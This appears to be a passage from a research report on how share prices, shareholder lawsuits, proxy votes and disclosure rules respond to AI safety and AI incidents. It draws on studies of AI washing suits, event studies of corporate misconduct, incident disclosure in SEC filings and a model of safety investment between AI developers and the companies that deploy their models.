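In a securities class action, people who bought shares at an allegedly inflated price sue together for damages. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 7 AI-related suits in American federal courts in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026.

Many of them allege AI washing, which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as exaggerating or falsifying a company's AI capabilities. Corporate Compliance Insights gives the example of Opendoor, which buys and resells homes. Its shareholders alleged that its pricing algorithm could not adjust to changing house prices as well as the company had claimed.

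The companies in the 15 suits from early 2026 lost $385 billion of market value at the end of the periods covered by the suits, which is usually when the alleged truth came out. That was 73% of the total for all securities class actions filed in those six months. These losses do not prove that investors had been paying a great deal for talk, because Cornerstone counts the whole fall in a company's value, whatever caused it, and lawyers choose companies whose shares have already dropped. Sasha Aganin of Cornerstone told CFO Dive (2026) that when a company that investors expect to grow quickly has a setback, its shares may fall sharply and a suit may follow.

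Cornerstone classifies the suits by the kind of AI business involved, so its figures do not show how many concern safety. Seven of the 15 were about developing AI and five about data centres. Suits over self-driving vehicles are the most likely to concern safety, and there were none in the first half of 2026, after four in the previous six years.

Shareholders sometimes sue over safety claims. In 2023 a group alleged that Tesla had exaggerated the safety of its driver-assistance software, and a federal judge dismissed the complaint in 2024.

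Boeing's shareholders ran into another difficulty when they alleged that the company had misled them about its commitment to safety before a panel blew out of one of its planes in January 2024. In July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed an order allowing them to sue as a class. According to Cornerstone, the court objected that they had not explained how to calculate how much the alleged falsehoods had inflated the share price on any given day.

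This makes shareholder suits a less reliable way to keep companies honest about safety. To collect damages for a false claim, shareholders have to show that it affected the share price. If investors care little about safety, a false safety claim is less likely to have done so, and the company risks less by lying.

### Votes on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Shareholders of American companies can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). These three companies receive most of the proposals about AI. Average support for these proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

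Most of the prominent proposals were requests for reports. One, made at all three companies in 2026, called for an explanation of how the company would keep its climate commitments given the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Another called for an assessment of the risks of using data improperly to train AI. Earlier proposals covered deepfakes, discrimination by generative AI and the effects of AI-driven advertising on human rights.

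A few shareholder proposals called for changing who oversees AI. At Alphabet, shareholders voted on whether to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for it. One such proposal, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, refers to AI risks to the human rights of users and others. At Amazon, a proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers won almost no votes.

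The results at Alphabet and Meta understate outside investors' support for the proposals, because the founders own shares with ten votes each. They control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If the founders voted against every proposal, 12.3% support at Alphabet means about 26% of the other votes were in favour.

| 2026 proposal | Company | Support | Support without founders' votes (estimate) |
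|---|---|---|---|
| Report on risks of improper training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on AI energy use and climate goals | Amazon | 18.4% | no special founder shares |
| | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Audit committee oversight of AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Opinion has also changed less than the decline in average support suggests. Between 2025 and 2026, support for the climate report at Amazon fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%, and support for the training-data report barely changed at Alphabet or Meta. So most of that year's fall in the average probably came from a change in which proposals reached the ballot.

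The selection of proposals that reached a vote was unusual in 2026 because the SEC's staff stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals from the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude seven that year, and none went to a vote. In 2025, it sought to exclude twelve, and four still reached the ballot. Across the market, submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

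These votes don't fit well with the claim that markets reward appearances. A report costs little to produce, so investors who valued paperwork should have supported asking for one, yet most voted against. They may have thought they had enough paperwork already. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta argued in response to the climate proposals that they already published the relevant information. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution.

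Another explanation is that most investors did not think the subject would affect the value of their shares. The training-data proposal, which had the most support among outside investors, mentioned risks to the company's operations and finances. It also mentioned public welfare, so we can't tell from the wording alone which concern attracted the votes.

A successful vote would not necessarily have made any AI system safer. None of the proposals Glass Lewis describes asked a company to run a particular safety test or delay a release.

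### When investors see through talk

The best evidence that investors can distinguish substance from talk comes from *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (Basnet, Elias and colleagues, 2025). They searched the annual reports of 2,615 American companies from 2005 to 2018 for 18 terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The study measures AI adoption, not AI safety.

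Two members of the team independently classified each mention, and a third settled disagreements. They called a mention actionable if the company gave a detailed plan for using the technology, speculative if the plan was vague or missing, and irrelevant if the term had little to do with the company's business. They then tracked the change in each company's Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to its book value, over the year after it first mentioned AI.

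Companies that announced concrete plans became more valuable relative to their book value. Vague mentions had no detectable effect by themselves, but companies that made only vague mentions, or none, lost ground when competitors announced concrete plans.

Basnet and colleagues also checked whether companies did what they had announced. After disclosing a concrete plan, companies increased their research and development spending by an average of 3.4% of their assets. This is a large change, since the average company in the study spent 6%. Part of the increase could reflect that innovative companies are more likely to write about AI. When the researchers accounted for the previous year's spending, the increase shrank to 2.2%.

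The contrast with vague talk is less sharp than it appears. Companies that made vague mentions increased their research spending by 1.9% of assets, although this result could be due to chance. The study found 92 cases of companies introducing vague mentions and 202 of companies introducing concrete ones, so a modest effect of vague talk would have been harder to detect.

Investors can also check whether a company has adopted AI more easily than whether its AI is safe. If a company says it will build an AI product, they can see within a few years whether it has the patents, staff and sales to match. Investors who believed an empty announcement will find out and be more careful next time. But when serious accidents are rare, a clean record is only weak evidence that a company has made its AI as safe as it claims.

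### How paperwork can bind a company

A company that publishes a safety policy for show may later be held to it. If it says in the policy that it tests every model for a particular danger before release, and it does not, shareholders may have a specific false statement to sue over. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* warns that an insurer may also scrutinise what a company wrote about its AI governance and controls in a later dispute over a claim.

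Liability of this kind makes a signal more informative. A careful company can promise to test every model at little extra cost, because it planned to do so anyway. A careless company that makes the same promise must either start testing or risk a lawsuit. In the certificate example, the $12 million of documents would then come with an expected legal bill, which is much larger for the company that is lying.

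The weakness of this argument is that companies can choose their words. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by shareholders of the clothing retailer Gap, who complained that it had warned of a risk without disclosing that the risk had already materialised. Cornerstone reports that the court saw Gap's warning about misjudging demand as industry-wide, and thought no reasonable investor would read it as a denial that Gap had already done so. An AI company that warns only that its models may make mistakes could make a similar argument. The Pomerantz Monitor, published by a law firm that sues companies for shareholders, argues that courts may give companies no credit for boilerplate warnings, but limiting the protection a company gets from a vague warning does not turn the warning into a promise.

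Candour also creates legal risk. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five leading AI developers in California, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups' evidence includes the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology could one day destroy humanity. Whatever the court decides, other companies' lawyers have a reason to advise saying less about severe risks.

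So the law may push companies towards vague statements, while investors may reward specific ones. Basnet and colleagues found that investors gave no credit for vague talk about AI adoption. If the same is true of safety, a company that wanted its safety statements to raise its share price would have to make promises that shareholders could hold it to. Researchers could test this by sorting the safety statements in company filings into concrete and vague ones and comparing how share prices responded to each.

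## The view that markets charge only for harm that comes back to the company

Even if investors could see exactly how safe every AI system was, and certificates and policy documents could no longer mislead them, a careless company's shares would fall only by what its failures were likely to cost the company itself. Investors would have no financial reason to value the company less for harming people who cannot sue it, stop buying from it or vote for someone who will regulate it.

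When a company harms people who have no dealings with it, economists call the harm a negative externality. People who hold this third view expect markets to punish some AI failures severely and ignore others that do just as much damage.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Suppose a company sells an AI image generator with two faults, each of which does $100 million of harm and would cost $20 million to fix. The first destroys customers' work, and the second lets users make fake nude pictures of real people. Customers who lose their work can demand refunds and switch to a competitor, which might cost the company $60 million. The people in the pictures have no subscription to cancel and may never learn whose software was involved, so the second fault might cost the company only $5 million. A company that answers to shareholders would fix the first fault and leave the second.

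The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, also uses non-consensual intimate images as an example. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. The report adds that companies have even less reason to prevent a harm when it is hard to trace to its source.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) made the same argument seven years earlier. It lists four ways harm to customers can hurt a company: lost revenue, a damaged reputation, fines and lawsuits. An unsafe vehicle can also injure pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose to ride in it, and its maker will tend to spend too little on protecting them. Good intentions may not be enough to change this. A company might prefer to sell facial recognition software that nobody could misuse, but without liability or regulation,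 the safeguards may cost it more than they save.

An investor who owns a slice of the whole market bears some of the harm that one company does to another. For example, a pension fund with shares in both a search engine and a newspaper group loses money if AI search takes away the newspapers' readers. But the search company's share price still depends on its own profits, so the fund would have to use its votes to influence the company, and most investors have voted against proposals on AI. Harm to people, as opposed to companies, may never affect the fund's portfolio.

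Ceccarelli and Wang's findings about share prices after ChatGPT's release are consistent with this view. In that study, the score for data privacy and security stood out, and a leak of customers' data is the kind of failure that leads to fines, lawsuits and lost business. Investors may therefore have marked the shares down because they expected the harm to come back to the company. To find out whether markets also charge for other harm, we need to compare failures by who suffered from them.

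### Share prices after misconduct, by type of victim

The cleanest comparison is in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017), which studied how share prices moved when British regulators announced that a company had broken the rules. From 2001 to early 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. In the United States, such news often comes out over several years, alongside private lawsuits, which makes the total loss hard to measure.

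The two regulators announced 341 cases in that period. Armour and colleagues kept those about listed companies, then dropped any in which the news had leaked early, the compensation was unknown, or other events could have moved the share price. That left 40 cases. In 26 of them the victims were customers or investors, such as people who had bought unsuitable mortgage products from an insurer. In the other 14 the victims were third parties, who had no dealings with the company. For instance, several banks had neglected checks meant to stop money laundering.

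The averages below cover the three days around the announcement and are percentages of each company's market value.

| | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change in value beyond fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their size than companies that harmed customers or investors, but their shares did not fall. They rose slightly, which could easily be chance. When the victims were customers or investors, the company lost the fine and compensation plus more than seven times that amount. Armour and colleagues interpret the extra loss as reputational damage, because customers and investors who learn that a company has mistreated people like them will deal with it only on terms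 that are worse for the company.

Misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertising, did not lead to larger losses than misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. This is evidence against a simpler explanation they also considered, that the shares fell because the company had to give up a profitable abuse.

Forty cases is a small sample, and the two groups may differ in how serious the cases were as well as in who was harmed. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have seen as clerical errors. When Armour and colleagues account for the size of the company and the penalty, the financial crisis and whether the company was in finance, the gap in reputational loss shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5. When they add back 40 of the excluded cases, shares fell by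 an average of 1.3% after harm to customers or investors and still did not fall after harm to third parties.

Research on pollution, where the victims are mostly strangers to the company, also supports this view. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, and that the size of the loss was related to the size of the penalty. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result, and again found no reliable loss beyond the penalties in more recent data.

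Investors react very differently when they are the victims. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that companies that had published false accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties.

If AI failures follow this pattern, a bank whose chatbot misleads its customers will lose far more market value than a company whose image generator produces humiliating images of strangers, even if courts fine both the same amount. This is a guess based on other industries, since none of these studies concerns AI.

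In the VoxEU column *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because reputational losses add to the penalty only when the victims are customers or investors. In their sample, the average third-party fine would have had to be about 14 times larger to cost shareholders as much as harming customers or investors did.

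### Whose risks a company has to disclose

The question of whose harm counts also comes up in disclosure rules. American companies have to describe in their SEC filings only the risks that matter to investors, a test called financial materiality. Defenders of the test argue that investors' interests are a good enough guide to what companies should disclose, because harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue.

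Under a different test, impact materiality, a company must disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. A rule that applies both tests uses double materiality. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards do this, although none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, which threatened their income and the freedom of the press. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that its AI might produce harmful content. It had not warned them about the kind of harm done to the Turkish media, and did not do so in its next annual report.

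If harm to others always came back to the company, the two tests would cover roughly the same risks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether they do.

### What companies disclosed about 1,901 AI incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They identified the organisations that had provided or deployed each AI system and gathered 18,229 filings from the 328 that report to the SEC. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, then sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages.

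Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it disclosed the risk or reported the incident afterwards.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
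| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed some kinds of harm far more often than others. They disclosed the type of risk in 67% of cases where an AI system made errors, broke down or had a security weakness, but in only 2% of cases of social system harm, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. They left out 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

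Companies also often mentioned only harm to themselves, such as lawsuits or lost revenue. This was true of the relevant passages in 365 of the 951 cases in which a company disclosed the risk at some point.

The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences in how much each company discloses don't fully explain it. Alphabet had already disclosed the risk before 66% of its system failures and 0% of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and 0% at Microsoft, and 61% and 4% at Meta.

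The size of the difference depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. They did not count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. When they repeated the comparison with only seven broad categories, the share of social system harms that companies left out fell from 98% to 58%. The share for system failures stayed at 33%, so a difference remained.

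### More disclosure, but not of everything

Companies now disclose much more than they did. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because incidents involving disclosed types of risk became more common, rising from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while the number involving undisclosed types hardly changed, at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. The falling share therefore doesn't show that harm to others has started to matter to investors.

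The improvement also passed social system harms by.

| Kind of harm | Share left out, earlier | Share left out, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the difference is whether the people harmed can make the company pay. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, seek compensation or stop using the service. When AI weakens a country's press, the harm falls on the public, and individuals rarely have a claim against the company.

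Disclosure increased after ChatGPT's release, in a period that also brought new European rules for online platforms and AI, and the data cannot separate these causes. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing a new type of risk, 94% were in 2023 or later, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous 12 months. Many companies seem to have been responding more to the general discussion of AI than to their own failures. This fits the view that markets reward the appearance of governance at least as well as it fits the argument about externalities.

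Incidents seldom changed what companies wrote. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and edited it without adding anything about the risk in another 44%. Only 23 incidents, about 1% of the 1,901, led to a revision that referred to the particular technology, product or harm. Tesla made one of these revisions in July 2022, when it responded to a fatal crash by mentioning its Full Self-Driving feature by name. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) similarly found, in their study of AI incidents and SEC filings, that companies specifically disclosed only 1.3% of incidents.

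American law gives companies some reason to keep quiet. Investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company is more exposed to legal action if it presents a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle such a case over the misuse of user data.

### Disclosure is not the same as cost

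Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. If a filing leaves out a risk, the harm may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have mentioned the cost.

Some of their results fit the first explanation. Companies left out the risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud and scams, a higher share than for system failures. In a typical case, criminals run deepfake advertisements on Facebook and people who fall for them lose money. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post, so Meta bears little of that loss.

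Amazon and Apple fit this view less well. Their AI systems injured workers or failed users, and such harms can come back to a company. Yet Amazon had disclosed the risk before only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple before only 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size, which would explain how even a harm that comes back to the company in full can be missing from its filings.

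The study also leaves out companies that do not report to the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Researchers could test whether the missing harms cost companies nothing by matching the same incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns, as Allmendinger and colleagues propose. Part of this work has begun. Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand.

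### When the companies in the chain do pay

Harm that does come back to a company can be a strong reason to invest in safety. Tsoy shows how this works when one company develops an AI model and several others build products on it. In the example of the travel agencies, the game has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
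3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone thinks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the sales. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, and b sets how expensive accidents are. The agency collects k safety examples, and the developer collects n. The exponent ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 because the developer's examples are less relevant to the agency's customers. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples count as much as 100 of the agency's own. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly accidents decline with training. If β is also 0.5, an agency needs four times as many examples to halve its accident costs.

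Suppose three agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). In the model, when one agency gains $100 by reducing its accident costs, $40 of that comes out of its rivals' profits, so the three agencies together gain only $60. The agency bases its decision on the full $100. Because of this competition, with β at 0.5, its chatbot gets about 40% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits.

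The agencies may still do too little for the public. Industry profit doesn't count travellers' interests, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. An appendix adds that harm, but the result is ambiguous because safer chatbots cause fewer accidents per customer but also make the service cheaper, so agencies serve more people. If training can prevent most of the harm, counting the harm to travellers strengthens the case for more safety investment.

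Competition has a second effect that works against safety. With more agencies in the market, each one sells less and gains less from a safer chatbot, so it invests less in training.

### Why the developer may do too little

The developer's safety training helps every agency at once, so it can be better value than training that each agency does alone. But the developer has already paid for the training by the time it bargains over fees, so the agencies can keep part of the benefit.

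Suppose another $1 million of training would save the agencies $1.5 million, and the developer can claim half of that saving through a flat subscription fee. The developer would recover only $750,000, so it does not do the training. With the values above, it collects only a quarter of the safety examples that would maximise everyone's joint profits, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own. The agencies would be better off if they all agreed to pay for more, but each bargains alone.

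Competition among the agencies can push investment in the other direction. An agency that refused to pay would have to compete without AI against rivals that had it, so the developer can charge more than the technology is worth to the industry as a whole. If competition is strong and the agencies leave all the training to the developer, the developer can invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy therefore concludes only that a developer may underinvest.

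A minimum safety rule can help whether it applies to the finished chatbot or to the developer's model. A rule on the finished chatbot has no effect on agencies that already exceed it, but a stricter one makes them train more and never leads the developer to train less. A rule on the developer's model may lead agencies to cut back on their own training, but the total does not fall. A rule that is too strict can drive the developer out of the market or lead agencies to give up the chatbot.

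These results assume perfect enforcement and depend on the details of the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that weak rules could make AI less safe. Tsoy attributes that result to the 2025 paper's simpler model, which has only one company using the AI and no explicit competition or bargaining.

### Who pays matters less than whether anyone does

In Tsoy's model, making the developer liable for accidents works only if the developer has to pay for harm that nobody was paying for before, even though the developer knows its AI system best.

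Suppose accidents cost an agency $10 per thousand conversations, and a new law makes the developer pay $4 of that. The developer raises its fee by $4, so the agency's total costs don't change, and neither do both companies' profits and safety investments.

If the developer instead must pay $4 for harm that used to fall on strangers, the two companies together have more to gain from preventing accidents. They also earn less from each customer, so they use the AI less and have less reason to invest in it. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the harm the developer now has to pay for.

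So the result in this model depends on the share of the harm that the developer and the agencies bear together. It assumes that both can pay. If an agency is too small to cover a serious accident, moving liability to a wealthy developer makes the companies bear more of the harm.

The cost formula also shows why Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. In the formula, accident costs fall smoothly as training data grows. This fits toxic replies and bad advice about bookings, but not a disaster that costs more than everything the developer and its customers own.

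### Using the law to make investors care

If markets charge only for harm that comes back to the company, governments can use fines and liability to make companies bear more of the harm they cause. This gives investors a reason to care about harm they used to ignore. The research on pollution supports this argument, because the companies' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties.

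Investors may add little to the penalty in such cases, but they can make managers feel it sooner, because the share price can fall as soon as investors expect a fine, possibly years before the company pays it.

Legal pressure appears to change what AI companies do. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over privacy in Illinois. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues note that changes like these followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than anything in the companies' financial disclosures.

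Disclosure may still help in some industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), which found that injuries fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those records had to cover specific safety failures, while most AI companies have given only general warnings.

Regulators can already impose large fines on technology companies. The maximum is 10% of worldwide revenue under Britain's Online Safety Act and 6% under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The EU AI Act sets a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices.

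Even these may not be enough when enforcement is uncertain. The company described earlier can pay $5 million to lower the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 1%, which is worthwhile only if it would bear more than 25% of the harm. If it would otherwise bear 5%, or $50 million, a fine has to add $200 million to what it expects to pay after such a harm. If the regulator wins only one case in four, the fine has to be $800 million. Under a cap of 7% of revenue, a regulator could impose that fine only on a company with annual revenue above $11 billion.

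Lawsuits may also be difficult to win. Bengio and colleagues note that a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their risk management private. Responsibility may be divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user. It is even harder to assign when AI agents work with little human oversight. It is unclear how well existing law can handle these problems, and cases such as the lawsuits against OpenAI may help to settle the question.

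Social system harms are the hardest to turn into a cost for the company, because there is often no individual victim who can sue, so a public authority would have to act instead. Competition authorities can act against the concentration of power, and other regulators can fine online platforms for some kinds of harm. Several governments' AI safety institutes may know more about the most capable models, but they can only test them and have no power to impose fines.

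## Whether share prices fall after AI failures, and for how long

If an AI failure is going to lead to lost customers, fines or lawsuits, the company's share price should fall as soon as investors hear about it. But many other things can move the price on the same day. Economists isolate the effect of the news with an event study, which compares the actual price change with an estimate of what it would have been without the news.

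### How an event study works

The researcher first takes a few months of daily returns from before the event and estimates how much the share usually moves when the market moves. Chinchankar (2022), in *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula for the next step:

abnormal return = actual return − α − β × market return

Here β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market, and α (alpha) is its average daily drift, which is usually close to zero.

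Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a sensitivity to the market of 1.2. On the day its AI system fails, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 5%. The shares would be expected to fall 1.2% because of the market, so the abnormal return is −3.8%, a loss of $76 billion.

News can leak early or take time to affect the share price, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over a window, such as the day before the news, the day itself and the day after. They then compare the total with the share's normal noise, meaning its usual ups and downs unrelated to the market's movements. By convention, the total must be about twice the noise to count as statistically significant.

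If this company's daily noise is 1.5%, a fall of 3.8% is about 2.5 times the noise and stands out. But noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so over ten days it is about 4.7%, and the same fall is only 0.8 times the noise.

| Window | Normal noise | A 3.8% fall as a multiple of noise | Smallest fall that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5% | 2.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 days | 2.6% | 1.5 | 5.2% |
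| 10 days | 4.7% | 0.8 | 9.5% |
| 60 days | 11.6% | 0.3 | 23.2% |

This is why lasting effects are hard to prove. If the total is still −3.8% after ten days, the true effect of the failure could plausibly be anything from a loss of 13% to a gain of 5%. A share that returns to its old price within a month may have recovered from the failure, or it may have risen for an unrelated reason while the damage remained.

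Averaging over many failures reduces noise, because unrelated price movements partly cancel out. With 120 independent failures, the noise in the average is about 0.14% for one day and 0.43% for ten days. A study of that size could detect an average ten-day loss of 1%, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in any single case.

### Getting the date and the comparison right

An event study works only if the researcher knows when investors heard the news, and companies seldom announce their own AI failures. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings, which American companies use to report important events between regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Investors are more likely to learn of a failure from journalists, regulators or users who post screenshots, and the story may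 come out over several days.

A share price study needs the day on which the news reached the market, and incident databases don't reliably provide it. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 1,036 are dated by when the harm began and the other 865 by when a database listed them. Either date is good enough for checking what a company wrote in its next annual report.

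The choice of failures can also distort the result. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, point out that nobody tracks AI incidents and their costs consistently, and that the existing databases rely partly on crowdsourcing. Researchers therefore mostly study famous failures. A plunging share price helps make a failure famous, so such a sample will tend to exaggerate the average fall.

Another source of error is spillover, in which news about one company moves the shares of others. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, which announced a long delay to its next generation of chips in July 2020. Intel's shares fell sharply, while those of its rival AMD jumped 17%. An analyst who compares Intel with an index of chip companies is partly comparing it with AMD. If AMD made up a tenth of that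 index, its jump alone would raise the index by 1.7%. The analyst would then overstate Intel's loss by 1.7 percentage points, assuming Intel's shares normally move one for one with the index.

Spillover can also hide a loss. If one company's accident makes investors nervous about every maker of self-driving cars, the industry index falls too, and the responsible company's fall looks smaller by comparison. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected competitors out of the index, comparing the share price only with the wider market, or looking at prices minute by minute.

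AI makes the problem worse because many companies depend on the same few suppliers. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*, used an event study to show that one company's AI ethics failure can hurt the companies that buy from it. Those customers may be in different industries, so an analyst can't remove the spillover just by dropping the company's direct competitors.

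### What studies of AI failures have found

In the largest study devoted to AI failures, *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) looked at 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they lowered the companies' market value. Small companies lost a larger percentage of their value than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones.

Failures of accuracy had the largest effect on share prices, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits the view that investors penalize harm that hurts the company itself, since inaccurate answers drive away paying customers, while the people a biased system treats unfairly are often not customers at all. But an inaccurate product is also a sign that the company is worse at AI than its competitors, so investors who cared only about market share might produce the same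 ranking.

In an undergraduate thesis, Chinchankar measured the abnormal returns of ten large American technology companies on days when news of biased AI broke and found no consistent effect, which agrees with the bottom of that ranking. But the test could easily have missed an effect. If each company's daily returns have noise of 1.5%, the average over ten companies has noise of about 0.5%, so only an average fall of nearly 1%, or almost $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, would have stood out.

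Even successful AI projects can lower a share price slightly. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found that the shares fell by an average of 0.176% over three days. An average fall of 0.2% in a study of AI failures would therefore be little more than the usual reaction to AI news, at least in Europe.

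### Smaller falls where the company had disclosed the risk

Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. An obvious explanation is that investors had partly allowed for the loss. If investors think there is a 20% chance that a company's AI system will cause a $1 billion loss, they value the company at $200 million less. When the failure happens, the company's value falls by only the remaining $800 million.

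If share prices already reflect investors' expectations about a company's safety, event studies understate the total penalty for weak safety. The fall on the day of an accident measures only how much worse the news was than investors expected. Shares in a company that investors have long considered careless may barely fall after its next accident, because they were already cheap.

Company size is another possible explanation. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight organisations, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, account for 87% of the incidents whose type of risk a company had disclosed. Song and colleagues found that large companies lose less after a failure, so differences between disclosed and undisclosed risks may partly reflect company size. Researchers could separate the effects of size and disclosure by comparing incidents within a single company. Meta would suit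 this better than Tesla, because Meta had disclosed the risk before 41% of its incidents, while Tesla had done so before 93%, which leaves few undisclosed risks to compare.

### An average fall of 21%

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports by far the largest estimate, an average abnormal return of −21.04% for five American banks and financial services companies in the short period around an AI incident. If a typical AI failure really cut a bank's value by a fifth, banks would have strong reason to spend heavily on preventing one.

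With five companies, however, one very large loss can account for most of the average. If four of them had lost 6% each, an 81% loss at the fifth would bring the average to −21%. An average this far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but that only means something bad happened to these companies at about the same time as the incidents.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with what AI incidents cost. A-Team Insight's *The Business Conduct Risk and Data Challenge Behind AI Adoption* reports an estimate by RepRisk, which sells data on companies' conduct, that an AI-related incident costs a financial institution $14 million on average, including lost business, fines and damage to its reputation. That is 21% of the value of a company worth $67 million, but 0.03% of the value of a bank worth $50 billion.

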